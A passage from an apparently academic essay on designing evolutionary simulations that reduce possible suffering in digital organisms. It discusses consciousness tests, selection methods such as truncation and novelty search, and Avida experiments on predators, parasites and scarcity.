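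Yudkowsky would allow several tests and let a program run if any one of them returns 0. This is safe only if no test ever wrongly approves a program. If five tests each wrongly approve 1 per cent of sentient organisms, and their errors are independent, about 5 per cent of sentient organisms will be approved by at least one test. A designer with imperfect tests should therefore require several of them to agree, though agreement adds little protection if the tests all depend on the same mistaken theory.

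The test also has to work without running the organism, because the test itself must not commit mind crime, as Butnaru pointed out in a comment on LessWrong. A program that reads each newborn's genome and refuses any brain with loops meets this condition. But it guarantees that the remaining organisms feel nothing only if feeling requires loops. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no test beyond trivial ones, such as refusing everything, and progress since then has been limited. Hoel reports that there are hundreds of theories of consciousness, and that the latest attempt to combine several of them into one probability gives anything from 1 to 80 per cent, depending on the assumptions.

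### Does an accurate predictor contain the mind it predicts?

Yudkowsky thinks the best model of a person might have to follow a simplified version of that person's mind. He compares this to predicting planets. Early astronomers used combinations of circles. Later models, which followed a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment, were accurate enough to reveal Neptune from small disturbances in the path of Uranus. Calling parts of the model of a person "abstract" wouldn't ensure that it feels nothing, because the program would still compute those parts and they would still affect one another.

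This is a serious worry, but it doesn't apply to every accurate model. A lookup table could match an animal's behaviour perfectly without any of the animal's thought processes, and an unfolded network has different wiring from the original. But both are enormous. A small program that reproduces everything a deer does in its lifetime probably works in much the same way as the deer's brain.

Tomasik makes a similar point in Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013). He finds it hard to imagine solving some very specific problems without computing the process in detail. He allows that this may just reflect a lack of imagination, and that large-scale approximations can sometimes ignore lower-level details.

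The danger therefore depends on how much of a real animal's behaviour the simulated one has to reproduce. A simple rule can make a deer run when a wolf comes within 30 metres. But the deer may also have to become more cautious over a winter, avoid the valley where a wolf nearly caught it, and gradually return when nothing more happens. Its program then needs to store bad events and let them influence many later decisions, which is much closer to what fear does in a real deer.

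### Parts of an organism that might suffer

Even if an organism as a whole feels nothing, some part of it might. In Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines*, Tomasik uses the term for smaller agents within a larger system that one might regard as suffering to some degree. An organism's brain may contain parts that favour fleeing, hiding or feeding, and only one of them gets control of the body. One could say that the losing parts' goals were frustrated, or that those parts merely signalled how good each action looked. Tomasik doesn't think one can tell which description is right from the workings of a single part.

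He thinks it is impossible to remove all suffering from simple processes without giving up computation, but he is unsure how much he cares about this suffering. Some philosophers would say that these processes don't suffer, because they think a mental state is conscious only if the whole system can think about it, act on it or report it.

If such parts do matter, the total amount of computation may be a better measure of harm than the number of organisms. A surrogate that does a few thousand multiplications would then be preferable to a scripted deer that makes decisions for 1,000 time steps. But this objection applies to every computer program, so it is a reason to use less computing in general rather than to avoid scripted organisms in particular.

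### Selection may bring feeling back

A designer may start with organisms that feel nothing, but mutation and selection will change them. Tomasik points out in the dialogue that sentience evolved on Earth, perhaps more than once, which suggests that it is useful. If it is also useful in the simulated world, selection will favour mutations that move organisms towards sentience.

The animat experiments show how this could happen. Albantakis and colleagues gave the animats four tasks that needed different amounts of memory. In the hardest task, the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, which meant combining what their sensors had detected over at least three time steps. Φ rose as the animats evolved, and rose more when the task needed more memory. Albantakis and Tononi (2015) explain in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*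 that brains with a high Φ did better because they fitted more mechanisms into the same number of elements and connections.

Other experiments suggest the same conclusion. *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) describes animats that evolved for 50,000 generations in a maze that they could not navigate well without memory. *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011) reports the result. According to *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012), ordinary neural networks also evolve the ability to integrate information.

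Albantakis and colleagues suggest that, if IIT is right about consciousness, their results help explain why it evolved. But these brains had at most four inner elements, and nobody has shown that a higher Φ means more feeling. The experiments do show that selection tends to produce loops when a task needs memory and the brain has to stay small. A designer who relies on the absence of loops therefore can't assume that brains that start without them will stay that way.

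The program could forbid loops by rejecting any genome that contains one. Its organisms would then need much larger brains to remember as much. They might also evolve ways around the rule. An animal that leaves a scent mark and smells it an hour later has stored a memory outside its brain, and a check of its wiring would not detect this. The program could instead let only bodies evolve, so that a deer's legs can get longer while its script stays the same. This keeps the third premise true, but it rules out any change in behaviour that the script doesn't already allow.

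Agarwal and Edelman doubt that anyone will use only zombie networks if consciousness makes a system work better. One of their proposals is to switch off an agent's self-model when it isn't needed. The self-model is the agent's representation of itself, which the agent normally experiences as simply being itself. They think suffering depends on this model, so an agent running without it during routine activity could not suffer. "Sentinel" programs would switch it back on for difficult decisions, especially when the agent was in danger.

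If organisms in the example run needed their self-models for only a tenth of their time after onset, the maximum number of felt life-steps would fall from 800 million to 80 million. But that tenth would include the wolf attacks. Agarwal and Edelman also expect agents to need the self-model while developing and learning new skills, so young organisms would have it switched on for much more of their time. The designer could keep the self-model off during attacks, but if it helps animals escape, more of them would die. And if the genome controlled the switch, selection could bring the self-model back whenever it helped.

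### What the simulation can no longer show

An engineer who wants a robot to walk loses little by using organisms that feel nothing, though the search may take longer or need a bigger network.

Scripted organisms are riskier as a background for the animals a researcher is studying. If every deer runs when a wolf comes within 30 metres, wolves may evolve to stop at 31 metres and wait for the deer to turn away. The researcher would then be studying how wolves adapt to a script. More varied scripts would help, but selection would still favour wolves that exploit weaknesses in them, just as it favours organisms that exploit the errors of a surrogate model.

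Forbidding loops could also distort estimates of how often something evolves. Six of the 13 perfect animats had loops, and the results don't show how many of those six runs would have succeeded without them. The error would probably be larger for behaviour that depends on memory, such as storing food for the winter, because a much bigger brain would have to evolve to produce it without loops.

A simulation designed to rule out feeling cannot show when or why feeling evolves. A researcher could run one world that forbids loops and another that allows them, and compare how many offspring the animals leave. This would show whether loops are useful. It would also show whether feeling is useful, but only if loops are what produce feeling, and in that case the animals in the second world might suffer.

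## Can selection work without starvation and killing?

Some research requires organisms that might be able to feel, because no script or statistical model would behave as they do. Designers can still change how the simulation selects parents, because selection only requires some organisms to leave more offspring than others.

### What selection requires

An equation that George Price worked out around 1970 makes this precise. Its simplest form is

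Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is any measurable trait, z̄ is its average in the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. An organism's fitness, w, is the number of offspring it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of wz minus w̄z̄. It is positive if organisms with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

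Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives this in a few lines. Suppose a fraction q of the population has a particular trait value. Its share of the next generation is q × w/w̄, so the share changes by q(w/w̄ − 1). Multiplying each change by its trait value and adding the results gives the covariance divided by w̄. This assumes that offspring have the same trait values as their parents. The full equation adds a second term, E(wΔz)/w̄, which is the average difference in trait value between offspring and parents, weighted by the parents' fitness. This term covers mutation and any other change not due to selection.

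Death does not appear in either term. An organism has a w of 0 whether it starves before breeding or reaches old age without offspring. A flood that kills half the population regardless of their traits causes many deaths but no selection, because the expected covariance is zero. Selection can also happen without any early deaths, for example if every animal lives out its span but the fast ones have three young and the slow ones have one.

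Frank reports that some critics dismiss the equation as a tautology. He agrees that it is true by definition, but still thinks it is useful. Its generality helps a designer because it applies to every way of making reproduction unequal, including painless ones. However, it covers only one generation at a time, and two populations that change equally in one generation may change differently in the next.

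### Two versions of one generation

One generation of the example run has 1,000 organisms with a full lifespan of 1,000 steps. Suppose that by step 300 they have found an average of 100 units of food, with a standard deviation of 20. In the first version, the worse-fed half starves at step 300, and each survivor later has two offspring. In the second version, all 1,000 organisms live their full lifespan, and the program copies the genome of each organism in the better-fed half twice, with a few mutations.

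In both versions, w is 2 for the better-fed half and 0 for the rest, so w̄ is 1. If the amounts of food follow a normal distribution, the better-fed half averages 116 units, which is 16 more than the whole population. The covariance is therefore also 16. Breeders call this difference between the parents and the whole population the selection differential, S.

The offspring won't inherit all of it, because some parents were simply born near food. The breeder's equation allows for this:

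R = H²S

R is the change in the average from one generation to the next, and H², the heritability, is the proportion of the variation that comes from genetic differences. Walsh's lecture notes *Short-Term Selection Response* (2023) give this version for offspring that are clones of one parent. For offspring of two parents, breeders use a narrower measure of heritability, h². If H² is 0.4, then R is 6.4, and the next generation finds 106.4 units on average. The full Price equation gives the same answer, because the offspring average 9.6 units less than their parents, and 16 − 9.6 is 6.4.

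The genetic response is therefore the same whether the worse-fed half starves or merely leaves no copies, provided that starvation removes exactly that half. Real starvation is less precise. If a fifth of the organisms that starved were typical members of the better-fed half, the survivors would average 109.6 units and R would be only 3.8. Letting only the better-fed half copy itself would then select more strongly than starvation does, and the designer would have to weaken that selection to match.

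The second version also contains more experience. Its organisms live a total of 800,000 steps after becoming sentient at step 200, compared with 450,000 in the first. Suppose a starving organism spends its last 50 steps at a valence of −5. The 500 that starve then add 125,000 to the total suffering. If the same organisms instead live on but stay mildly hungry, at a valence of −1 for 700 steps each, they add 350,000, almost three times as much. The second version is better for the organisms only if those extra steps are reasonably good. The designer could ensure this by giving every organism enough food once the program has recorded its score.

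### How strict should the cut-off be?

The version with copying is an example of truncation selection, in which only individuals that score above a cut-off reproduce. Its strength depends on the selection intensity, i, the number of standard deviations by which the parents' average score exceeds the population's. Walsh gives the intensities below for a normally distributed score. The gains are for the feeding example, and the last column assumes constant variation and heritability.

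| Share that breeds | Selection intensity | Gain per generation | Generations needed to gain 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 11.2 | 6 |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 14.0 | 5 |

A stricter cut-off can therefore reduce the number of organisms simulated. With 1,000 organisms per generation, breeding from the top tenth requires 5,000 organisms in total, compared with 10,000 when breeding from the top half. But the benefit soon diminishes. According to Walsh, the selection intensity for the top 1 per cent is 2.67, only about one and a half times the figure for the top 10 per cent.

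*The "New Synthesis"*, an article on evolutionary genetics, points out that an organism's reproductive capacity limits how much selection there can be. If only a tenth of the population breeds, each couple needs twenty surviving offspring to keep the numbers up. Many animals could not reproduce that fast, but a program can copy a genome any number of times.

Geneticists knew before 1979 that truncation is the most efficient way to push a trait in one direction. In *Efficiency of truncation selection*, Crow and Kimura (1979) found that efficiency falls only moderately if the sharp cut-off is replaced by fitness that rises in a straight line over a range of one or two standard deviations. In the feeding example, with the range centred on the average, the gain per generation would fall by about 4 per cent for a range of one standard deviation and 14 per cent for two.

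Selection is much weaker when an organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. The selection differential is then the variance of the score divided by its average, which is 400/100 = 4 instead of 16. A gain of 64 units would take 40 generations and 40,000 lives. A designer who wants a given amount of evolution from as few lives as possible therefore has a strong reason to use a cut-off.

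A cut-off may also resemble selection in nature. Wallace (1989) claims in *Analyzing variation in egg-to-adult viability in experimental populations of Drosophila melanogaster* that most organisms are culled by rank, with low-ranking individuals tending to die early in development and the surviving adults coming mostly from the top ranks.

### Ways to end a life

A simulation still has to remove organisms that don't starve eventually, because a computer has room for only so many. Gershenson (2018), in *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, argues that evolution would stop if an organism could maintain itself indefinitely, and says that this commonly happens in digital evolution. Programmers have used the death of digital organisms to introduce novelty. But new organisms only need the space, and a simulation can remove the old ones without making them suffer.

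If the program halts an organism without warning, the organism feels nothing, but others might notice that it is gone. An animal whose mate disappears may search for it for a long time, and may grieve if its mind is rich enough. The program can avoid this by halting a whole generation at the same step, but then the researcher can't study anything that requires generations to overlap, such as parents teaching their young to hunt.

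Another option is to make organisms infertile when they would otherwise have died. Animals could breed on their own in the simulated world, but only after storing enough energy, and those that fell short would receive enough food to live on. Fitness would still depend on how well they did in that world, so the designer wouldn't have to define a score. Their lives would still have to end eventually, but selection would act through fertility instead of death. However, an animal with a strong drive to breed might suffer if it kept failing. In Greg Egan's short story *Crystal Nights* (2008), a billionaire evolving intelligent digital creatures erases and starves huge numbers of them. Once they begin to talk about grief, he abolishes natural death, reduces their fertility to zero and selects among their ideas instead. Many of them keep trying to make children, and some kill themselves.

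The program could also save an organism's complete state and stop running it, so that someone could revive it later. If each state takes up 10 megabytes, the million organisms in the example run need 10 terabytes, which is easily affordable. Saving only the genome isn't enough because, as Gershenson notes, clones can develop differently, but he thinks it is easy to also preserve what a digital organism has acquired during development. Reviving an organism takes much more computing than storing it. Running all million for another 1,000 steps each would take as much as the original run, so a designer might store them all and never revive any.

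### Does a painless end harm the organism?

The formula for total suffering counts only steps with negative valence, so a painless death adds nothing to it. Whether such a death harms the organism in some other way is an old question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death, Epicurus made perhaps the most influential argument that death can't harm the one who dies. He argued that it can't harm us while we are alive, because it hasn't happened, or afterwards, because we no longer exist.

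The usual reply is the deprivation account, on which death is bad because it deprives us of good things we would otherwise have had. On this account, halting an organism at step 300 spares it something bad if it would have starved over the next 50 steps, but harms it if it would have had 700 more pleasant steps. So the better the designer makes the organisms' lives, the more harm it does to end one early, even painlessly.

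Critics ask when the harm takes place, since the organism is no worse off before its death and doesn't exist afterwards. Another difficulty, described in the encyclopedia, is that being deprived of something doesn't always harm us. Few people would say that dying at 90 harms someone by depriving them of another two centuries. An organism that stops at step 1,000, when its whole generation was always going to stop, may be in a similar position. There is a stronger case that an organism has lost something if it stops at step 300 because of a low score while its neighbours live on.

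Rubio (2021) rejects the deprivation account. He argues that its flaws affect every view on which death is bad only because of what it prevents or leads to, and he also rejects views that death is bad in itself or as a final outcome. If he is right, the usual explanations of why death is bad give a designer no reason to think that painlessly halting an organism harms it. There could still be some other moral objection to doing so.

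Unlike an animal, a simulated organism can be stored, which makes it unclear whether it has died. Gershenson describes death as the irreversible end of the process of life, and asks whether a living system died at all if someone can create it again with the same organisation. His answer depends on what life is. If life is a kind of organisation, a stored organism still has it, but if life is computation, the organism may have died when the program stopped. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is somewhat indeterminate whether a temporary ending counts as death. The deprivation account doesn't require an answer, because an organism that stays in storage forever misses just as many good steps as one that the program deletes.

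### The designer has to choose a score

In every version with a designed score, someone has to decide what counts as doing well. Crow and Kimura's *Some Genetic Problems in Natural Populations* contrasts breeders, who can select on any trait they like, with nature, where the only criterion is the probability of surviving and leaving descendants. The designer of a simulation, like a breeder, can choose which traits to select on.

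If an animal's score counts only the food it eats by step 300, a mother that feeds her young will score worse than one that eats everything herself, and parental care will tend to disappear. The designer could also count the food she gives away, but would then have to decide how much it is worth compared with food she eats. The same problem arises for resistance to disease, hiding places and every other advantage. In nature these values follow from how many descendants an animal leaves, so nobody has to choose them.

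Even with a sensible score, a cut-off can change what evolves. Suppose only animals that find more than 100 units can breed. One animal always finds 95, while another gambles and is equally likely to find 60 or 130, which also averages 95. If offspring are proportional to the score, both can expect the same number. With the cut-off, the gambler breeds half the time and the cautious animal never does. Wallace cites a similar point from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, that selecting from the upper end of a distribution tends to favour members of the more variable of two populations. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history, and population size* compares these two rules and others, and finds that the way organisms reproduce affects how much risk they evolve to take.

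Some results stay the same when the rule for choosing parents changes. *Evolving Nutritional Strategies in the Presence of Competition* describes simulated foragers that evolved different degrees of tolerance for an unbalanced diet. In the main version, a forager could breed only if it reached a certain condition within 500 iterations, and fitter foragers then had more offspring. In another version, the first tenth of the population to pass a cut-off became the parents, however long this took. Under both rules, moderate to high competition favoured more tolerant foragers. But populations never went extinct under the second rule, so it would not suit a study of extinction.

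### Keeping the population varied

Truncation also reduces genetic variation. *Deep scoping*, a study of simulated plant breeding, found that truncation selection raised the average genetic value while making the plants more alike. Some favourable gene variants disappeared, so the best plant the population could still produce got worse. The loss is especially large with clones, because copying can't combine one parent's strengths with another's. Walsh notes that choosing the best clones gives a larger gain at first but greatly reduces the genetic variation available to the next generation.

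Breeders can slow the loss of genetic diversity by choosing parents partly for how different they are. *Optimal cross selection for long-term genetic gain in two-part programs* measured how efficiently breeding programmes turned genetic diversity into genetic gain. With one cycle of selection a year and a limited budget, truncation selection (breeding only from the top-ranked candidates) with many parents scored 39.0, and a method that balanced gain against lost diversity scored 48.2. With six cycles a year, truncation selection fell to 9.9 and the balancing method to about 40.

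Novelty search goes further and ignores how well an organism does. The program describes each organism's behaviour with a few numbers, such as where it ended up and how far it travelled. It then calculates

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

where the d's are the distances to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. If k is 3 and the distances are 1, 2 and 3, the novelty is 2. The most novel organisms become parents.

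Novelty search can help when the obvious score is misleading. Suppose food lies behind a long wall, and an animal has to walk away from it to get round the end. A score for closeness to the food penalises the first animals to walk the right way, but novelty search rewards them for going somewhere new. It also rewards animals that fall over in unusual ways, so it carries the same risk to the organisms as a surrogate search that favours uncertain candidates.

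Quality-diversity methods combine novelty with a score. The designer divides possible organisms into a grid, for example by ten classes of body size and five periods of the day when the animal is active. The program keeps the best organism it has found for each of the 50 cells, and a new organism competes only with the current occupant of its cell. A mediocre night forager can therefore keep its place even if every day forager finds more food. The wing experiments with surrogate models used a grid like this.

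These methods only partly solve the problem, because the designer still has to choose which differences count. The methods also distort estimates of how often something evolves. For example, if the grid reserves a place for large nocturnal animals, the program will keep any it finds, even in worlds where competition would have eliminated them.

### Bringing back luck

In nature, a poor forager sometimes survives because a predator catches its neighbour instead, and the forager's unusual genes may be useful many generations later. A strict ranking removes this kind of luck, because an organism below the cut-off never breeds. Chance still affects the score, for example when an organism is born near food.

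The program can put some luck back by adding a random number to each score before ranking the organisms. In the feeding example, random numbers with a standard deviation of 20 would reduce the gain per generation from 6.4 units to 4.5. A few poor foragers would then breed in place of good ones, without any of them going hungry.

Bad luck in nature often affects many animals at once. A drought can kill nearly everything in a valley, including animals with excellent genes. The program could imitate the effect on the gene pool by making all the animals in a randomly chosen valley infertile for a season. But without droughts, the animals would never evolve ways to prepare for them.

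## What is lost when predators and hunger are removed?

Predators and food shortages determine which animals breed, but animals also adapt to them. In a simulated world without wolves, nothing favours an animal that can hear wolves coming, however the program chooses which animals breed. Researchers have measured this kind of loss by evolving the same simulated organisms with and without an enemy.

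Most of these experiments used Avida, a platform whose organisms are short computer programs. Each organism's genome is a list of instructions that it runs to collect resources and reproduce. Avida measures time in updates, and the average organism runs 30 instructions per update. Few people would think that such simple organisms suffer, so the experiments are harmless, but this simplicity also limits what they can show about animals. *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013), an Avida study, acknowledges that not everyone thinks such results apply to biological species.

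### Prey that evolve without predators

In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), Wagner, Zaman and colleagues evolved prey that had to eat ten units of food before they could reproduce. In 30 runs, mutations could add an instruction for attacking other organisms, and some lineages became predators. In another 30, predators could not evolve. Each run lasted about 19,500 prey generations.

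Prey that evolved with predators used information from their sensors in 9.4 per cent of the instructions they ran, compared with 5.0 per cent for prey that evolved without them. They also became better at finding food. When the researchers blinded the fully evolved prey to food, those that had evolved with predators lost about 10 per cent of their fitness, and the others lost almost none. The researchers then had the two kinds of prey compete in worlds without predators, with each population facing all 30 populations of the other kind. Even there, the prey that had evolved without predators did worse. Their typical population won 7 of its 30 contests, compared with 23.5 for the typical population that had evolved with predators. The researchers think that the prey that evolved with predators had reused parts of their escape behaviour for foraging.

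The researchers also tested what happens when prey don't need to look for food. Prey that evolved getting food just by moving were worse at avoiding predators, which successfully attacked them about 22 per cent more often. The researchers advise caution about this result because they had to change much else about the environment to get it.

Predators have their effect partly because they evolve too. In *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Fortuna and colleagues explain that selection keeps changing direction in these simulations because new hunting and escape behaviours appear and old ones vanish.

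Some parts of predation matter less. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes AI agents that learned by reinforcement learning instead of evolving. Agents that couldn't damage predators moved much like agents that could, and survived about as long, because both had mainly learned to evade. In such a world, a designer could probably leave out fighting back without losing much, but this wouldn't make the chase less frightening.

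### Parasites and complex functions

The clearest evidence of what is lost when enemies are removed comes from an experiment with parasites. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) gave host organisms resources for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, called EQU, checks whether the digits of two binary numbers match. It takes at least five basic operations, but hosts received no more resources for it than for the easiest function. A parasite could infect a host that performed the same function as it did, and then took 80 per cent of the host's processing time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them.

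The researchers attribute this to what they call the parasites' memory. When parasites attack hosts that perform a common function, a mutant host with a different function escapes and spreads, until parasites evolve that function too. The host's descendants could go back to the old function, but many parasites could still attack them, since parasites often perform four or five functions at once. The functions that still protect hosts are increasingly complex.

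Parasites also kept different lineages of hosts alive. The last common ancestor of all living hosts typically lived 3 per cent of the way through a run with parasites and 70 per cent of the way through a run without them.

Organisms without an evolving enemy may have less to adapt to. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) notes that complexity in a single Avida niche rises, then levels off at a limit set by how much information the niche contains. It proposes a model in which predators and prey have strings of attack and defence letters in their genomes. Each side keeps giving the other something new to match, so complexity can potentially keep growing.

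### Do the victims have to die?

The parasites in Zaman's experiment slowed their hosts' reproduction instead of killing them, so the large difference in complexity didn't depend on killing. In *Saved by the Symbiont* (2026), Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues tested the role of death more directly. Their hosts went through regular periods of stress, which killed only the hosts that performed the same task as their parasites. In a control, the program killed similar numbers of hosts at random.

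None of the control populations evolved any of the three hardest tasks. With parasites and frequent stress, hosts evolved these tasks significantly more often. The complexity therefore came from which hosts died, not from the deaths themselves, as the Price equation would suggest. A program could presumably get a similar effect by making the same hosts infertile instead of killing them, if it also gave the parasites the extra offspring they got from killing.

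A weak penalty may have no effect. When stress occurred an eighth as often and killed only half of the hosts with matching parasites, complex tasks were no more common than in the control. A designer who weakens an enemy too much may get the drawbacks of simulating it without the scientific benefit.

### Scarcity and the advantage of being rare

Hunger affects evolution differently from predators, because the food one animal eats is no longer there for others. Suppose a valley produces 900 units of seeds and 300 units of insects per season, and has 1,000 animals that each eat only one of the two. If 950 eat seeds, they get about 0.95 units each, while the 50 insect-eaters get 6 each. The insect-eaters have more offspring and become more common until there are 250 of them and 750 seed-eaters, when every animal gets 1.2 units. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, meaning that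 a type does better when it is rare. The total number of animals also matters, since with 2,000 animals, each would get half as much.

A fixed score, by contrast, wouldn't reward an animal for being rare. If eating seeds is always worth 5 points and eating insects 4, insect-eaters do worse in every generation, however few of them are left, and truncation selection on this score wouldn't change that. Unlike a predator or parasite, a fixed score also can't change in response to what the organisms evolve.

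Scarcity can preserve variety without predators or parasites. Acosta and Zaman (2022), in *Ecological Opportunity and Necessity*, kept the total supply of resources in Avida constant but divided it into 1, 4, 10 or 20 kinds. Hosts without parasites became as diverse with four resources as hosts with parasites did with one, and with 10 or 20 resources, parasites reduced diversity. But hosts with parasites evolved to perform harder tasks at every number of resources. A designer can therefore often get variety by dividing up a limited supply, but may lose complexity without parasites.

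The layout of the world also affects what evolves. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes programs that copy themselves. When they couldn't steal energy, they became more complex if they interacted only with neighbours, and more genetically diverse if any program could meet any other. Designers can therefore use layout as a harmless way to increase either complexity or diversity, though not both at once.

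Simulated worlds with shortages can produce behaviour that nobody specified. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated over 60,000 agents that had no score to maximise but had to find water, energy and material for building offspring. In one example, every agent that started on dry land had died from lack of water by step 5,000. Agents evolved to travel far inland for resources, and some evolved to kill others and eat what they had been carrying. These behaviours appeared more reliably in larger worlds. If such agents could feel, a designer who shrank the population to reduce suffering might lose the behaviour the simulation was meant to produce.

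### Capture that only lowers a score

A designer can keep the predators but make capture harmless. The review *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes robots that evolved as predators and prey. Prey could move twice as fast as predators but could detect them only within half a centimetre, while predators could see prey up to a metre away. The chase affected only the scores used to choose parents. The review describes six different pursuit and evasion strategies from a single run of 100 generations, so killing isn't necessary for this kind of evolution.

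Harmless capture changes the ecology. Real predators eat prey and produce more predators, so the numbers of both can rise and fall together. The program could imitate this by adjusting how many offspring each side has. Avida researchers already limit these swings. In *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History*, predators' attacks fail when there are too few prey, which prevents extinctions. Harmless capture also lets prey learn from being caught. Prey rarely survive capture in nature, so evolution may favour inborn fear more strongly there than in the simulation.

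Prey still have to flee when capture is harmless, because captured prey leave fewer offspring and selection would continue to favour prey that are afraid of capture. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of the million organisms in the example run spends 50 steps fleeing after sentience onset, and that predators catch half of them, which take 5 steps to die. Making capture harmless would remove 2.5 million life-steps of dying but leave 50 million of being chased, though dying may be much worse per step.

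### Scripted predators

Designers can replace the predators with scripted ones that don't go hungry. The simplest replacement is an obstacle that never moves. Wagner and colleagues put barriers of various lengths in their worlds and found that they had no detectable effect on how much prey used sensory information.

More elaborate scripts work better. Zaman and colleagues tried a fixed mixture of parasites taken from halfway through an earlier run, and also replayed the changing mixture from an entire earlier run. In both cases the parasites couldn't adapt to the new hosts. Their test statistics imply that a randomly chosen population with coevolving parasites would be more complex than one without parasites about 92 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The figure is roughly two-thirds for the fixed parasites and a little over 60 per cent for the replayed ones, compared with the 50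 per cent expected if parasites made no difference.

Scripted enemies keep up some of the pressure but do not adapt to new defences. Hosts drove the replayed parasites extinct in 30 runs, compared with 12 of the original runs. A scripted wolf would probably be easier to outwit in the same way, and scripting would spare only the wolf from suffering, since the deer would still be chased.

### Contests over points

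The chase isn't always necessary. A program can compare two genomes, determine which organism would have won, and transfer points that count towards reproduction. The attack and defence strings in *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* could work this way, although in that model the losing prey die. The program could also divide a fixed number of points among all the organisms with the same strategy, which would reward rare strategies without making any of them go hungry.

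Both kinds of contest can keep opponents adapting to each other. But if the program never simulates the chase, nothing will evolve to run faster, hide or give an alarm call.

The program would also need many different opponents. Zaman and colleagues tested a procedure that needed less computation. They picked one host that could resist the current parasite, then one parasite that could infect that host, and repeated this for up to 50 rounds. The resulting hosts were no more complex than those that had evolved without parasites. With only one parasite at a time, little stopped hosts from returning to functions that earlier parasites had attacked. Keeping a whole population of opponents adds organisms to the simulation, and some of them may be able to feel.

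If organisms don't perceive their points, losing a contest can't feel bad. Losing processing time, as Avida's hosts do, might not hurt either. An organism running at a fifth of its normal speed could have the same experiences more slowly, though the world would seem to move five times as fast. Direct contests between animals, such as fights over territory or mates, are riskier because an animal that minds losing may try harder to win, so selection could make defeat feel worse over time.

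### Breeding places instead of food

A simulation can limit the number of places for newborns and give every organism enough to eat. Avida already does some of this. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains that Avida's organisms differ in fitness because they compete for memory space and processing time. In the runs without predators, Wagner and colleagues limited the population to 700 and removed a random organism whenever a birth would have pushed it above that limit.

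Limiting the number of breeding places keeps the population from growing without limit and favours organisms that reproduce quickly. But if all the places are alike, a rare type gets no advantage. Acosta and Zaman found that when hosts without parasites had only one resource, making more tasks available didn't increase their diversity. A designer could restore some of the advantage of being rare by providing several kinds of place, such as burrows and tree holes, and limiting each separately. Food would still have no effect on which animals breed, so there would be little selection for good foraging, food storage or migration. Animals might also become worse at escaping predators, if the result from Wagner's test without foraging holds up.

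An animal that keeps finding nest sites occupied might be frustrated for much of its life. The program can avoid this by assigning nest sites and not giving animals a drive to look for them, but then they won't evolve ways to find or defend a home.

### Changing tasks

The designer can also occasionally change which traits earn offspring. A population often gets stuck when every small mutation makes its organisms less fit, even though a larger change would help. A new environment can make some of those small mutations useful, so the population can start improving again. Nahum, West and colleagues found in *Improved Adaptation in Exogenously and Endogenously Changing Environments* that Avida populations often became fitter after spending time in other environments. The benefits were especially strong in environments that favoured rare types.

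Environmental changes don't have to be harsh to help populations evolve new abilities. In a doctoral thesis, Canino-Koning (2017) compared changing environments and found that populations in benign ones were best at discovering tasks and exploring new possibilities. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) explain that static environments typically select only for immediate performance, while changing ones can keep a population among genotypes where useful mutations are more common.

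But the designer has to know which tasks to set. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), programs evolved to solve mathematical problems. A hand-designed sequence of steadily harder problems failed, while one that followed the steps of an earlier, unguided run did much better. So if the organisms could feel, finding a good sequence might require the kind of unguided run that the designer wanted to avoid.

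Tasks that change also can't respond to the organisms as an enemy does, unless the program chooses each new task based on what they have evolved. If the program changes tasks only between generations, no organism has to live through a change. The changes may still cause harm indirectly. ScienceAlert's *new evidence reveals evolution itself may actually be evolving* reports that digital populations evolved higher mutation rates when periods of change alternated with periods of stability. Most mutations are harmful or have no effect, so more organisms might be born with defects that make their lives worse.

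### When removal defeats the study

An engineer loses very little by removing enemies if a score can lead to the same design. In an earlier Avida experiment that Zaman and colleagues describe, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations without parasites, because hosts received larger rewards for harder functions, so selection favored evolving the simpler steps first. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations in the experiment with parasites, though the two experiments differed in other ways. An engineer who doesn't know the intermediate steps could use contests between evolving designs instead.

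Removing predators and hunger can also ruin an estimate of how often something evolves. EQU evolved in 0 per cent of populations with equal rewards and no parasites, 34 per cent with parasites, and 46 per cent with graded rewards. Graded rewards therefore produce EQU, but not at the rate found with parasites. As with a surrogate model, a researcher would need some full runs, in this case with parasites, to measure the bias.

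If a simulation is meant to reconstruct a particular history, the loss from removing predators and parasites depends on what they did in that history. *From Cues to Signals* used Avida to study how prey evolve warning signals and mimicry, which influence what predators eat. A simulation without predators could not reconstruct the history of a warning signal. Removing predators and parasites only from periods that nobody is studying is also risky. Zaman and colleagues started some populations with hosts that could already perform the logic function EQU. Without parasites, the complexity of these populations fell to about the level of populations that had started simple and never had parasites. Animals could lose old defences in the same way before the period of interest begins.

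Research on feeling may not need predators if it concerns, say, why animals enjoy company. But a researcher who wants to know how fear evolves has to include something worth fearing. Harmless capture might be enough, since captured prey would still have fewer offspring. That would prevent the deaths, but the prey would still be afraid if the experiment worked.

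## Can organisms be judged before they are able to feel?

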